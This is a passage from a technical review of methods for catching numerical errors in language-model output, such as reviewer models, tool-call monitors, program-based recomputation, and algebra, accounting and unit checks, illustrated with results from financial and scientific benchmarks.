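The program raised no false alarms because of how Panda built the test. It checks only relationships that hold exactly in the clean data, and Panda calculated some missing figures from those same relationships, such as total liabilities from assets minus equity. These relationships may not hold exactly in real filings.

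When it checked 30 relationships instead of 15, the program found every error but also flagged every clean statement. One problem was a rule that expected cash from investing to match capital expenditure, its only component in the data. Cash from investing also includes acquisitions and sales of investments, so the two figures can differ by more than 1,000% in a correct statement.

No checker can solve this from the statement alone. Suppose Cisco's inventory figure is $0.1 billion too high. The listed assets then add up to $18.3 billion, which leaves $16.7 billion for the unlisted ones instead of $16.8 billion. Both amounts are plausible, so neither a program nor a language model could determine which statement is right. The checker would need the amounts of the unlisted assets or another place where the inventory figure appears.

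### A runtime monitor on tool calls

Panda's checkers read finished statements. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a runtime monitor on agents, which are models that call tools, such as a weather service or a patient database, before answering. The tools were simulations, so Gurram could recompute what they should have returned.

The monitor has three layers and doesn't use a language model. The first layer withholds the answer after a second tool error or badly formed call. The second layer records expressions of uncertainty in the model's reasoning but takes no action. The third layer withholds the answer if it contains a number that no tool returned.

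Gurram inserted errors by replacing one value in the model's first tool call before the call ran. The new value was wrong but valid in form, such as Manchester instead of London or a date 180 days off, so the change amounts to a selection error.

On 374 tasks with such an error, the first layer fired on 3.2%, compared with 3.5% of the same tasks without one. The altered call ran normally, so there was no tool error to detect. The third layer can miss these errors for a similar reason, because a temperature for Manchester is still a number that a tool returned.

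Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs with the same model and task, one with an inserted error and one without. The error raised the share of wrong answers from 52% to 75%, but a panel of three language models judging the same answers found a rise of only 2.5 percentage points. The panel compared each answer with a short description of the task and never saw what the tool should have returned, so this result doesn't show that models are poor checkers.

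Gurram also tested the monitor on GPT-4o-mini's ordinary mistakes. Over 600 tasks, it withheld about a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

The first layer was responsible for that gain. In a separate run without the monitor, the model gave wrong answers to 85% of the tasks that this layer stopped, compared with 56% of all tasks. The figure for the third layer was only 24%, partly because it wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers. It would also withhold a correct average or total that no tool had returned. A strict groundedness check has the same problem with derived numbers.

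Even the small gain may not be real. Gurram first scored these answers with a crude text match, and later rescored them with a program that checks the tool calls and the values in the answer. Under the new scoring, 100 of the 186 withheld answers were wrong in the separate run, while 186 answers chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong ones. The first layer also depends on a badly designed interface. When Gurram told the agents which inputs each tool accepts, most of the badly formed calls disappeared and the layer fired on only 2.7% of tasks.

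### Spreadsheets, reports and scientific papers

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) includes 100 workbooks with inserted errors of ten types, among them double counting, an aggregation error. The workbooks have 21 sheets on average. The models had to find and repair the errors without knowing their type or place, and they could run code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected an average of 50.4% of the cells that needed changing but fully repaired only 12 workbooks. Repairing a workbook is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so the model probably detected more errors than it fixed. The test has no error-free workbooks, so it can't measure false alarms.

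He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, inserted 4,123 errors into 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. GPT-4o found 57% of the reasoning errors, such as wrong calculations and contradictory figures, but only 28% of its flags for such errors were correct. People found 44% of them, and 85% of their flags were correct. GPT-4o is an old model, and it may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to write the errors.

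Newer models did much better on scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The numerical errors ranged from slight mismatches between figures in the abstract and the text to percentages that add up to more than 100. The mathematical errors included flipped signs and missing factors. Where results differed between the two fields, the table shows both ends of the range.

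| Reviewer | Numerical errors found | Mathematical errors found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 80% | 74–78% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 80–91% | 76–91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 56% | 33–40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 79–84% | 55–78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt and tools | 87–91% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4–13% | 2–11% |
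| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 58% | 45–62% |

The prompt made a large difference for Claude and Gemini. In astrophysics, tools that let Claude run code added 12 points on numerical errors and 16 on mathematical ones. The tools made no significant difference in machine learning, where the papers had fewer calculations to check.

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the reviewers unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, less than 10% of the flags on these copies were false. This can't be compared directly with Panda's much worse-looking result, because Panda measured the share of clean documents that a model flagged, not the share of flags that were false. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 flags on the 15 machine learning papers, and nine were false. That is 13% of the flags, but up to nine of the 15 papers could have received a false flag. Flags about mathematics were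 the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

### Whether a second model fills the gap

A second model can find many errors that confidence signals miss. Its judgment doesn't depend on whether the first model would repeat its answer, so in principle it can catch an error that the first model makes every time. GPT-5.5's results on scientific papers suggest that a good reviewer finds most numerical contradictions in a document.

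A wrong formula that a model uses consistently creates no such contradiction. The small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested detected when two numbers disagreed but usually accepted a wrong number that appeared twice. Most insertion studies don't test whether larger models share this weakness. *SpreadsheetBench 2* comes closest to testing this, because a wrong formula in a workbook changes every cell that depends on it and leaves the results consistent with one another. The models did poorly on this benchmark, though the size of the workbooks and the need to repair them may explain much of the poor performance.

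Litvak's results also suggest that errors are hard to find when nothing in the text contradicts them. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement about which measures the study had used. A margin calculated without weights is similar, because it also leaves out a step.

Different reviewers also find different mistakes, since the best one alone found 71 of the 93 errors. But using more reviewers means more comments to read. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors, and Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were false alarms.

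Before relying on a model as a reviewer, an operator should therefore test it on correct documents of the kind it will check, and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. If it flags nearly all of them, as most models did in Panda's test, staff still have to check every document. The operator should also insert the mistakes its own system tends to make. For the two-segment company, that would mean replacing the 13% margin with 25% and recalculating every later figure from it, so that the reviewer can't find the error just by looking for inconsistent numbers.

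## Recomputing answers with programs

Either of these lines of Python calculates a margin for the two-segment company:

```python
(90 + 40) / (900 + 100)       # 0.13
(90 / 900 + 40 / 100) / 2     # 0.25
```

The line of code that divides total profit by total revenue shows that the reported 25% is wrong, but the line that averages the segment margins returns the same 25%. Both lines run without an error message and do their arithmetic exactly.

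The answering model can write a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, and the system reports the program's result, which removes arithmetic slips. Alternatively, a separate component can recompute an answer the model has already given and flag it if the results differ. This can also catch a wrong formula or operand, provided the component doesn't copy them from the answer.

### Programs that produce the answer

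Two methods from 2022, program-aided language models (PAL) and program-of-thought prompting, have the model write its reasoning as a short program, which an interpreter runs. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from FinQA in which the task is to find a company's total segment revenue in 2001, leaving out one minor segment. The program stores the other four revenues (2.5, 2.7, 2.4 and 1.7 billion dollars) under descriptive names and adds them to get 9.3. The names make it easy for a reader to check each figure against the table.

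Running the calculation in an interpreter prevents addition errors such as 90 + 40 = 120, but it doesn't always prevent a skipped row. A program that opens the spreadsheet and sums a whole column includes every row. If the model types in the figures instead, as in the FinQA example, it can leave one out, and the program will correctly add up the rest.

Some systems ask the model to repair a program that fails. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes up to three attempts if the program crashes or its results are missing or inconsistent. Averaging two margins causes none of these problems, so it would not trigger another attempt.

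### How much programs help

Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, compared two ways of solving 2,238 financial problems: using programs and reasoning in words. They corrected problems from four existing sets and added about 900 new ones. The hard problems need about ten operations on average, and the easy ones fewer than two. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.2% of the true value.

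| Model | Hard, worded | Hard, program | Easy, worded | Easy, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 81.1% | 89.1% | 88.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5% | 83.6% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.4% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.5% | 61.8% | 83.5% | 74.9% |

Programs helped most on long calculations by models without special training in reasoning. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points on the hard problems but by only about one point on the easy ones. QwQ did worse with programs, presumably because it was poor at writing them. GPT-4o also used fewer tokens on the hard problems with programs (54,000) than with worded reasoning (173,000). DeepSeek-R1 needed 742,000 tokens of worded reasoning to match GPT-4o's accuracy with programs.

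Newer models gain less from using programs. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about the fees, interest and minimum payments in real credit card agreements. When answers within 5% of the correct value counted as correct, using programs raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76.7% to 79.0% and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 77.6% to 79.1%. Llama 3.3 gained the most, at 6.2 points.

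One reason may be that newer models make few errors in short calculations. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) had models do standard financial calculations without a program. Mistral-7B got 29 of 100 right, while GPT-5 got 49 of 50.

Zhao and colleagues used 95 annual reports from 19 Chinese liquor companies and asked for 14 common measures. The table shows accuracy on five of them and the average over all 14.

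| Measure | Qwen3-235B, worded | Qwen3-235B, program | GPT-oss-120B, worded | GPT-oss-120B, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 92.6% | 90.5% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Net margin | 60.0% | 52.6% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Quick ratio | 49.5% | 81.1% | 55.8% | 40.0% |
| Receivables days | 35.8% | 67.4% | 37.9% | 68.4% |
| Inventory days | 2.1% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 25.3% |
| Average of all 14 | 59.7% | 67.3% | 67.6% | 72.6% |

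Programs improved accuracy on average but lowered it for some financial measures. Operating cash flow, for example, needs no calculation because the model only has to find it in the report. On this measure, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 92.6% when it reasoned in words to 68.4% when it used programs. Zhao and colleagues suggest having the model answer simple look-ups directly and using programs only for calculations.

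Part of the average gain may not come from running code. In the program condition, the model also had to list the figures and formulas it needed before writing any code, and that step alone could help. The results for single measures are also less certain than they look, because each company contributed five annual reports and a model could make the same mistake in all five.

These comparisons all use financial questions, so they don't show how much programs help with science problems, where a model also has to choose physical formulas and convert units.

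### Mistakes that survive exact arithmetic

Qwen3-235B got nearly half of the net margins wrong when using a program. Net margin is net income divided by total revenue, a single division, so arithmetic is very unlikely to be the reason. The model received financial statements for both the group and its parent company, which contain similar figures, and may have used the wrong set.

The results for receivables days and inventory days support the same conclusion. Receivables days, the average time customers take to pay, is 365 divided by the ratio of revenue to average receivables. Inventory days is calculated the same way, with the cost of goods sold in place of revenue and inventory in place of receivables. The arithmetic is equally hard, but GPT-oss-120B got 68.4% right on one and 25.3% on the other. The difference must come from the choice of inputs, the definition the model used or the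 answer key.

On FinQA, Khatuya and colleagues' system uses GPT-4 to write the programs and an interpreter to do the arithmetic. It got 75.3% of the answers right, so about a quarter still didn't match the answer key.

Two reviews of wrong answers give a rough idea of which mistakes a calculator would leave in place.

Hiray and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that Zhao and colleagues tested. In 35 of them the model applied the wrong formula or contract rule, such as simple interest where the agreement required compound interest. In 27 it missed a condition, such as a minimum fee. Only seven contained a calculation slip, often a miscount of the days between two dates. Some answers had more than one fault. These counts are consistent with the model's overall results, in which programs reduced the share of wrong answers by only a tenth, from 23.1% to 20.8%.

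Tang and colleagues found more calculation slips, which made up 32 of the 80 DeepSeek-R1 errors they sorted. The rest were 21 wrong formulas, 20 misunderstandings of the question and 7 wrong inputs. They describe these as errors made with programs, but the examples they print show reasoning in words. In one, the model priced an option at $5.44 instead of $5.46 because it rounded intermediate results too much, which a program would normally avoid. Without the slips, 48 errors would remain in the formula, the inputs or the reading of the question.

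Tang and colleagues also had a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turn DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into programs, which fixed 91.7% of the calculation errors on the hard problems. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.8%.

Giving a model the right formula can help even more. Tang and colleagues built a library of about 3,100 financial functions, each with a description and working code, and gave GPT-4o up to three relevant ones per question. GPT-4o was already writing programs, and with the functions its errors on the 238 hard problems fell from 40 to 20. With passages from a financial encyclopedia, accuracy fell by about a percentage point.

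This gain may be smaller in ordinary work. Tang and colleagues generated the new problems using functions from the same library, so GPT-4o may sometimes have received the exact function used to generate the question. A company that defines its own measures could create similar conditions by storing an approved formula for each one.

### Recomputing an answer already given

To check a reported number, a separate component has to do five things. For the 25% margin, they would look like this:

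1. **Extract the claim.** The checker finds the number in the answer and records what it describes, here the margin of the whole company for a given year, in percent.
2. **Identify the formula.** The company's margin is total profit divided by total revenue.
3. **Fetch the operands.** The accounts give profits of 90 and 40 and revenues of 900 and 100.
4. **Run the calculation.** The result is 130/1000, or 13%.
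5. **Compare.** The reported figure is 12 percentage points too high, far more than rounding could explain, so the checker flags it.

Each step can go wrong. If the checker records the wrong year, it fetches the wrong operands. If it can't find an operand, it can't recompute the answer.

The comparison needs a tolerance because both the source and the answer may contain rounded figures. *FinGround*, a system by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) that checks financial answers, accepts a calculated value within 0.5% of its own result. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) allows a difference of half a unit in the last reported digit, which is 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal and half a million dollars for a figure in whole millions.

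Each rule accepts some answers that the other rejects. Suppose growth was 1.34% and the model reports 1.3%. The 0.5% rule rejects this correctly rounded answer because the difference is 3% of the true value, while the half-unit rule accepts it. Now suppose a total is $42,300 million and the model reports $42,150 million. The 0.5% rule accepts this because the error is 0.35%, but the half-unit rule rejects it.

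Small errors are common enough for the choice of tolerance to matter. In the credit card test, 72.4% of GPT-5's answers with programs were within 0.2% of the correct value and 79.0% were within 5%, so nearly a quarter of the answers that failed the stricter test would have passed the looser one. Some of these may be rounded differently, but a wrong fee or a missed day of interest can also change a result by less than 5%.

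### How well recomputation detects errors

*FinGround* splits an answer into single claims and checks each one according to its type. The six types are stated numbers, dates and periods, facts about a company or person, comparisons, references to regulations, and calculated values. *FinGround* looks up stated numbers in the tables. For calculated values, it picks one of 47 formula templates, takes the operands from the tables and recomputes the result. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4o's judgments gives the verdicts.

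Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which contained 4,847 claims. Calculated values made up 13.8% of the claims and had the highest error rate, at 28.4%. The table compares its F1 scores with those of SelfCheckGPT, a detector that checks an answer against others sampled for the same prompt.

| Type of claim | SelfCheckGPT | FinGround | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
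| Stated numbers | 68.2 | 88.1 | 19.9 |
| Dates and periods | 74.1 | 92.3 | 18.2 |
| Companies and people | 79.5 | 95.6 | 16.1 |
| Comparisons | 70.8 | 89.7 | 18.9 |
| Regulations | 71.6 | 91.8 | 20.2 |
| Calculated values | 71.3 | 90.2 | 18.9 |

*FinGround*'s score of 90.2 on calculated values is high, but its gain of 18.9 points is not evidence for recomputation in particular, because it gained about as much on claims that involve no calculation. SelfCheckGPT was also a weak baseline, because Guo and colleagues ran it with a text-similarity measure, on which two sentences that differ only in one number can score as nearly identical.

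FActScore is a more informative comparison. It also splits an answer into single claims, but it has a language model check each one against the source without recalculating it. It scored 76.7 over all claims and 58.4 on calculated values, about 15 and 32 points below *FinGround*. This pattern is expected if a groundedness check misses derived numbers and recomputation catches them.

Guo and colleagues also write in their abstract that existing detectors miss 43% of the calculation errors that need recomputing, but this figure comes from a comparison with FActScore alone. On 200 calculated claims, FActScore caught 57% of the errors and *FinGround* caught all of them. The two systems differ in several ways besides recomputation, so the 43-point gap doesn't measure the effect of recomputation alone. The 200 claims may also have been unusually easy, since *FinGround* had an F1 of 98.5 on them.

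Better retrieval explains part of *FinGround*'s advantage over other systems. On FinQA, GPT-4o with worded reasoning made claims that the source contradicted or didn't support 18.6% of the time. With *FinGround*'s retrieval, this fell to 11.3%. The full *FinGround* system, which also checks claims and rewrites those it rejects, reduced the rate by a further 68%, to 3.6%. However, its final answers were no more accurate, at 75.1% compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o.

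*FinGround* was also weaker on small errors. It caught 71.4% of the errors in 50 claims whose wrong values were within 5% of the true ones, compared with about 90% of all errors. With so few claims, the true figure could easily be 12 points higher or lower. The 0.5% tolerance can't fully explain the missed errors, which included amounts of money that were off by up to 2%. Guo and colleagues suspect that the model that matches claims to evidence can mistake a close value for the right one. A stricter numerical comparison caught 89% of these small errors but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 points.

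*FinGround* also missed errors in calculated values when it hadn't retrieved the operands. These made up more than half of the errors it missed in a pilot with analysts.

Recomputation is cheaper than agreement signals and depends less on which model wrote the answer. It cost about $0.003 per question in this test, compared with $0.062 for SelfCheckGPT, which has to generate five more answers. When Guo and colleagues applied *FinGround* to answers by Llama and Claude models, its overall F1 fell by three to four points, but its F1 on calculated values fell by only 1.8 points.

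### Where the checker gets its formula and figures

*FinGround* infers the formula from the claim. If the answer only gives "the company's margin" as 25%, the natural template is profit over revenue, and the check exposes the error. But if the answer describes 25% as the average of the two segment margins, the checker could choose an average too and confirm the wrong result.

In *VeriFin*, the reported answer does not influence the formula. A language model proposes a formula from the question and the filing, but the system accepts it only if an approved source supports it. The source can be an operation stated in the question, the filing's record of which lines add up to which totals, a list of standard definitions, or a definition in the filing's text. The operands come from the machine-readable figures that US companies file with their accounts, and they must match in line item, period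 and unit. If the system can't establish a formula or an operand, it gives no verdict.

Hall and colleagues built a test of 600 questions from company filings. When Qwen3-30B answered them, a language model judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. *VeriFin* accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. With 87 wrong answers, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 4%.

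*VeriFin* can still reject correct answers. In one comparison, it gave no verdict on 1.2% of the questions, and 7.8% of its verdicts were wrong. It accepted none of the 92 wrong answers in the comparison, so these errors, about 46 in all, must have been rejections of correct answers.

The test also suits the method, because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same records of totals that *VeriFin* can use as a source of formulas. All 15 measures are totals or differences, such as current assets and gross profit, not ratios like margins. *VeriFin* also accepted no wrong answers on selected questions from FinanceBench, but that set had only 67 questions and, in the reported comparison, 21 wrong answers.

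Checking a calculation requires independent figures as much as an independent formula. Rajpurohit and colleagues built an assistant in which Python does all the calculations and a validator checks that every number in the answer matches a calculated result. When they asked about NVIDIA's revenue and margins, the assistant loaded a sample file with AMD's figures. Python calculated the growth correctly and the numbers in the answer matched, so the validator passed an answer that presented AMD's results as NVIDIA's.

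Rajpurohit and colleagues then measured this problem by changing one figure in the passage that the answering model read. The model's accuracy fell from 50% to zero, but the agreement among its samples rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.59. A check against the altered passage caught 35% of the errors, while a check against the original passage caught 77%. With DeepSeek-R1-8B as the answering model, the two checks caught 68% and 90%, respectively. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound, since in normal use the checker would also have to find the right passage by itself.

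The simplest way to build a checker is to ask the answering model for a second program, but that program is not very independent of the original answer. Suppose the model uses a wrong formula on 50 of 1,000 questions and repeats it in the checking program for 40 of them. The check catches 10 of these errors and confirms the other 40. A different model may repeat fewer of them, though the tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 found that models from different companies still share more errors than expected by chance.

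A checker that reads the question independently can also disagree with a correct answer. Tang and colleagues corrected a question about "the change in total cost of revenue" between two years. The cost had fallen from 51,896 to 48,881, so both −3,015 and −5.81% are reasonable answers, but the answer key accepted only the percentage. If the answering model gives the amount and the checker calculates the percentage, the checker will flag an answer that many readers would accept. The operator can avoid some of these false alarms by having the system ask users whether they want the amount or the percentage before it answers.

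## Checking steps with algebra, constraints and solvers

A symbolic check tests whether a statement the model has written obeys a fixed rule. If the model writes 90 + 40 = 120 in its working, that statement fails the check, whatever the sum is for. The check can therefore find an error without the right formula and operands for the question, which a program would need to recompute the company's margin.

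The wrong margin can pass such a check. A model that reports 25% might write 90/900 = 10%, 40/100 = 40% and (10% + 40%)/2 = 25%, and all three equations are true. A rule that margin times revenue must equal profit would expose the mistake, because 25% of 1,000 is 250 and the company's profit is 130. The errors a symbolic check catches therefore depend on its rules.

*FinRule-Bench* (2026) defines an accounting rule as a function that returns true or false for a table. Rules for algebra, units and logic have the same form.

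| Rule | What the model writes | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal expressions | $(x+1)^2 = x^2 + 1$ | At $x = 2$ the sides are 9 and 5 |
| Accounting identity | Assets 500, liabilities 300, equity 180 | Liabilities and equity add up to 480 |
| Total against its parts | Total profit 135, segment profits 90 and 40 | The parts add up to 130 |
| Units | Force = density × volume | The right side is in kilograms, not newtons |
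| Logical constraint | Alice and Bob both own the cat | Each pet has one owner |

### Checking algebra as the model writes

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, a study from the Technion in Israel, checked equations while a model was still writing its solution. The system works in three steps:

1. **Extract.** A program searches the incoming text for finished equations. It splits a chain such as $a = b = c$ into $a = b$ and $b = c$.
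2. **Test.** SymPy, a computer algebra program, calculates both sides. If the equation contains variables, it substitutes sampled numbers for them and compares the results.
3. **Hand back.** If the sides differ, the system stops the model and deletes whatever it wrote after the faulty step. It then adds a message that gives the two values and says the step needs redoing.

The message doesn't include the correct step, so the model has to find it. The system interrupts at most three times per question. Each check runs while the model keeps writing and takes 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. An interruption deletes only a few tokens on average.

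The researchers test equations by substituting numbers because symbolic simplification can be slow or fail. Agreement at a few sampled values doesn't prove that two expressions are equal, but unequal expressions rarely match at every sampled value. If SymPy can't evaluate an equation or runs out of time, the model continues without interruption.

The program also skips equations that have a single symbol on one side and equations whose two sides contain different variables. This avoids false alarms from definitions and from equations to be solved. A definition such as $x = \theta/A$ names a quantity, so it would fail a test with random values. An equation to be solved, such as $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$, is true only for certain values of $x$.

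These crude filters exclude $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x = 1$, which is always true, because only the left side contains $x$. They let through $x^2 = 3x$, which would fail at most values of $x$ even if the task is to solve it. The system also can't check reasoning in prose, and it tests each equation without reference to the problem, so every equation can hold even if the model misreads the question or chooses the wrong method.

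Elimelech and colleagues tested three models on 2,700 easy to intermediate ASyMOB problems, with five attempts per problem. An answer is "flagged" if it has at least one failed equation.

| Model | Correct, unchecked | Correct, checked | Answers flagged | Gain on flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% | 6.4 points |
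| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% | 6.0 points |

Checking increased the number of tokens by 6 to 7%, far less than resampling each answer several times would. Accuracy on unflagged answers hardly changed, which suggests that the gains came from the corrections. However, the only baseline was the model writing without interruption, so a message that asks the model to recheck a line, without giving any values, might produce some of the same gain.

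The checker found a failed equation in 22 to 72% of the wrong answers that the models gave without interruption, depending on the model. With the messages, the models correctly solved 21 to 51% of the problems behind these flagged answers. The messages probably explain only part of this improvement, because a model that solves a problem on only some attempts would get some of these right on a second attempt without them.

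A failed equation is also weak evidence that the final answer is wrong. Of Qwen3-30B's unchecked answers, 37.6% were wrong, but the same test would have flagged 53 to 55%. Even if it caught 72% of the wrong answers, about half of the flagged answers would have been right. A right answer can be flagged because the model wrote a wrong line and corrected it later, or because it wrote an equation that holds only under the problem's assumptions, such as $\sqrt{4x^2} = 2x$ for positive $x$. The check is better suited to correcting steps than to choosing which answers staff should review.

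The gains were largest on problems a model solved inconsistently. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems it had solved in one, two or three of four unchecked attempts. Models generally gained less on problems they had failed all four times, which would include any they got wrong the same way each time. Confidence signals also miss those repeated errors. A flag could still be useful there, since a person can fix a step that the model can't.

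*interwhen* (2026), an earlier system that checks reasoning as it is written, has a similar limit. According to the paper, building checkers that flag only real violations is feasible, but ensuring that they catch every violation is hard, especially when some rules are implicit.

### Logical constraints

Some problems consist of conditions that restrict one another. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each own a different one of three pets: a cat, a dog and a fish. If the model has established that Bob has neither the dog nor the fish, he must have the cat. A later claim that Alice has the cat would leave Bob without a pet, so a program can reject it without solving the whole puzzle.

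*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a model make one claim of this kind at a time. A program lists the remaining options for each person, removes those that each new claim rules out, and reports any contradiction to the model. Of 14 puzzles, Claude Haiku solved none with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 12 with the checks, and all 14 when the program also showed which unknown had the fewest options left.

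Most of the benefit may come from these hints. In a separate comparison, the model solved every puzzle with hints alone and 72% with checks alone. On six financial problems, the model got all six right with the checked version and five with ordinary reasoning, which is too small a difference to show an effect.

The program guarantees only that each claim is consistent with the claims it has already accepted, so an invented claim passes if nothing contradicts it. For example, if the model's first claim is that the company's margin is 25%, and the program has no rule linking margin to profit and revenue, it accepts the claim and tests later ones against it.

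### Rules for financial documents

Financial documents suit symbolic checks because many of their figures must add up. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LAVA*, describe a system built at the Canadian bank BMO to check mortgage applications. They tested it on about 1,000 scanned documents, such as payslips, tax forms and bank statements, with several dozen rules in five groups:

- **Content:** a payslip must state regular pay.
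- **Conditions:** if the current insurance deduction is zero, the total for the year must not exceed the legal cap.
- **Several steps:** the number of the pay period must match the start date and the pay frequency.
- **Simple arithmetic:** the ending balance must equal the starting balance plus deposits minus withdrawals.
- **Arithmetic with conditions:** net pay must equal gross pay minus deductions, rounded to two decimals, using the stated total for deductions if there is one.

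For the two arithmetic groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a formula using figures from the document, and a separate program calculates the result. Another model call checks whether the formula fits the rule and requests a new one if it doesn't. The table shows the share of responses that didn't exactly match the experts' answers.

| Version of the system | Simple arithmetic | Arithmetic with conditions |
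|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5% | 7% |
| Without the arithmetic part | 10% | 56% |
| Plain text instead of structured tables | 8% | 48% |
| Page images only | 9% | 66% |

Removing the arithmetic part raised the error rate on the harder rules from 7% to 56%. That part includes both the formula review and the calculator, so the increase doesn't measure the benefit of exact arithmetic alone. Losing the layout of the tables raised the error rate almost as much, because the calculator then often received the wrong figures.

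*LAVA* handles the other three groups with a component called the symbolic reasoner, but this is just a prompted language model. The full system's responses were wrong 28% of the time on the rules with several steps.

A model can also change an operand so that the sum matches a stated total. In one example from Shu and colleagues, a payslip's deductions add up to 7,733.44, but the stated total is 7,633.44. The faulty output changes one deduction from 660.50 to 560.50 and reports that the total is correct. The altered sum would pass an arithmetic check, so the checker must also compare each operand with the document.

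*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks company filings, and most of its accuracy comes from fixed rules. In the paper's example, a company reports assets of 100, but its current and noncurrent assets are 60 and 45, so the total should be 105. The researchers tested systems on 1,000 known rule violations, and a system had to state both the reported value and the expected one. A program with fixed checks and no language model succeeded in 86.7% of cases. Adding agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised this to 87.7%, but three of the six models tested made the result worse. In a smaller test, removing the fixed checks lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 60 with GPT-6.1-sol.

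An automatic rule engine had already recorded every violation in this test, which favors a program that applies the same kinds of rules. The test also included no correct filings, so it doesn't measure how often the checks raise false alarms. When the inserted errors were more varied, the checks of 15 accounting relationships in Panda's program caught only about half.

Many wrong answers don't break any accounting rule. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by earliest cause.

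| Cause | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 |
| Wrong definition, formula or interpretation | 32 |
| Figures that can't be compared, such as different units | 8 |
| Wrong period | 3 |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting identity | 2 |

The pattern is clear enough to show that testing the arithmetic alone would have caught very few of these errors, although nobody checked this sorting by hand. One agent, asked how significant a segment of Caterpillar was, divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. The division was correct, as in the margin example, but the expected denominator was the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%.

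Wang found a much larger share of calculation errors among the unanimous errors on FinQA than Guan and colleagues found among the errors of agents. Wang's category includes wrong formulas, which Guan and colleagues count separately. FinQA also gives the model the relevant excerpt, while the agents had to find their own data.

*FinVerify* checks periods, units and definitions as well as arithmetic. For example, it rejects an answer in dollars if the question asks for billions of dollars. It gives no verdict if it can't find the evidence needed for a check that applies. On questions it could check against figures and totals filed with the US regulator, it accepted only one of 96 wrong answers. On FinQA, where it had only the excerpt, the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 83.9% without checking to 89.0%. On TAT-QA it rose from 90.9% to 92.1%. Guan and colleagues didn't test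 the checks separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

### Units and dimensions in science

A dimension check tests whether both sides of a formula describe the same kind of quantity. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) represents each quantity as a list of exponents for length, time and mass. Density is mass divided by length cubed, or $(-3, 0, 1)$. Multiplying quantities adds their exponents, so the formula for the buoyant force on an object in a fluid, $F = \rho g V$, works out as follows:

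$$\underbrace{(-3,0,1)}_{\text{density } \rho} + \underbrace{(1,-2,0)}_{\text{gravity } g} + \underbrace{(3,0,0)}_{\text{volume } V} = \underbrace{(1,-2,1)}_{\text{force } F}.$$

If a model leaves out $g$, the sum is $(0,0,1)$, which is a mass, and the check fails.

*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) explains the method with the same formula and notes that the check does not cover pure numbers such as $4\pi$. A margin is also a pure number, so 13% and 25% both pass.

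Omitting a factor that has no units can be a serious and repeated error. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested models on radiation treatment calculations. One task requires a correction for the distance from the radiation source, which is the square of a ratio of two distances and so has no units. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left it out in 19 of 20 calculations, and in 14 of 20 when set to reason more. In a sample problem, the omission changed the result by 3%. A dimension check would accept the answer with or without the correction, but a program with the full formula would find the mistake.

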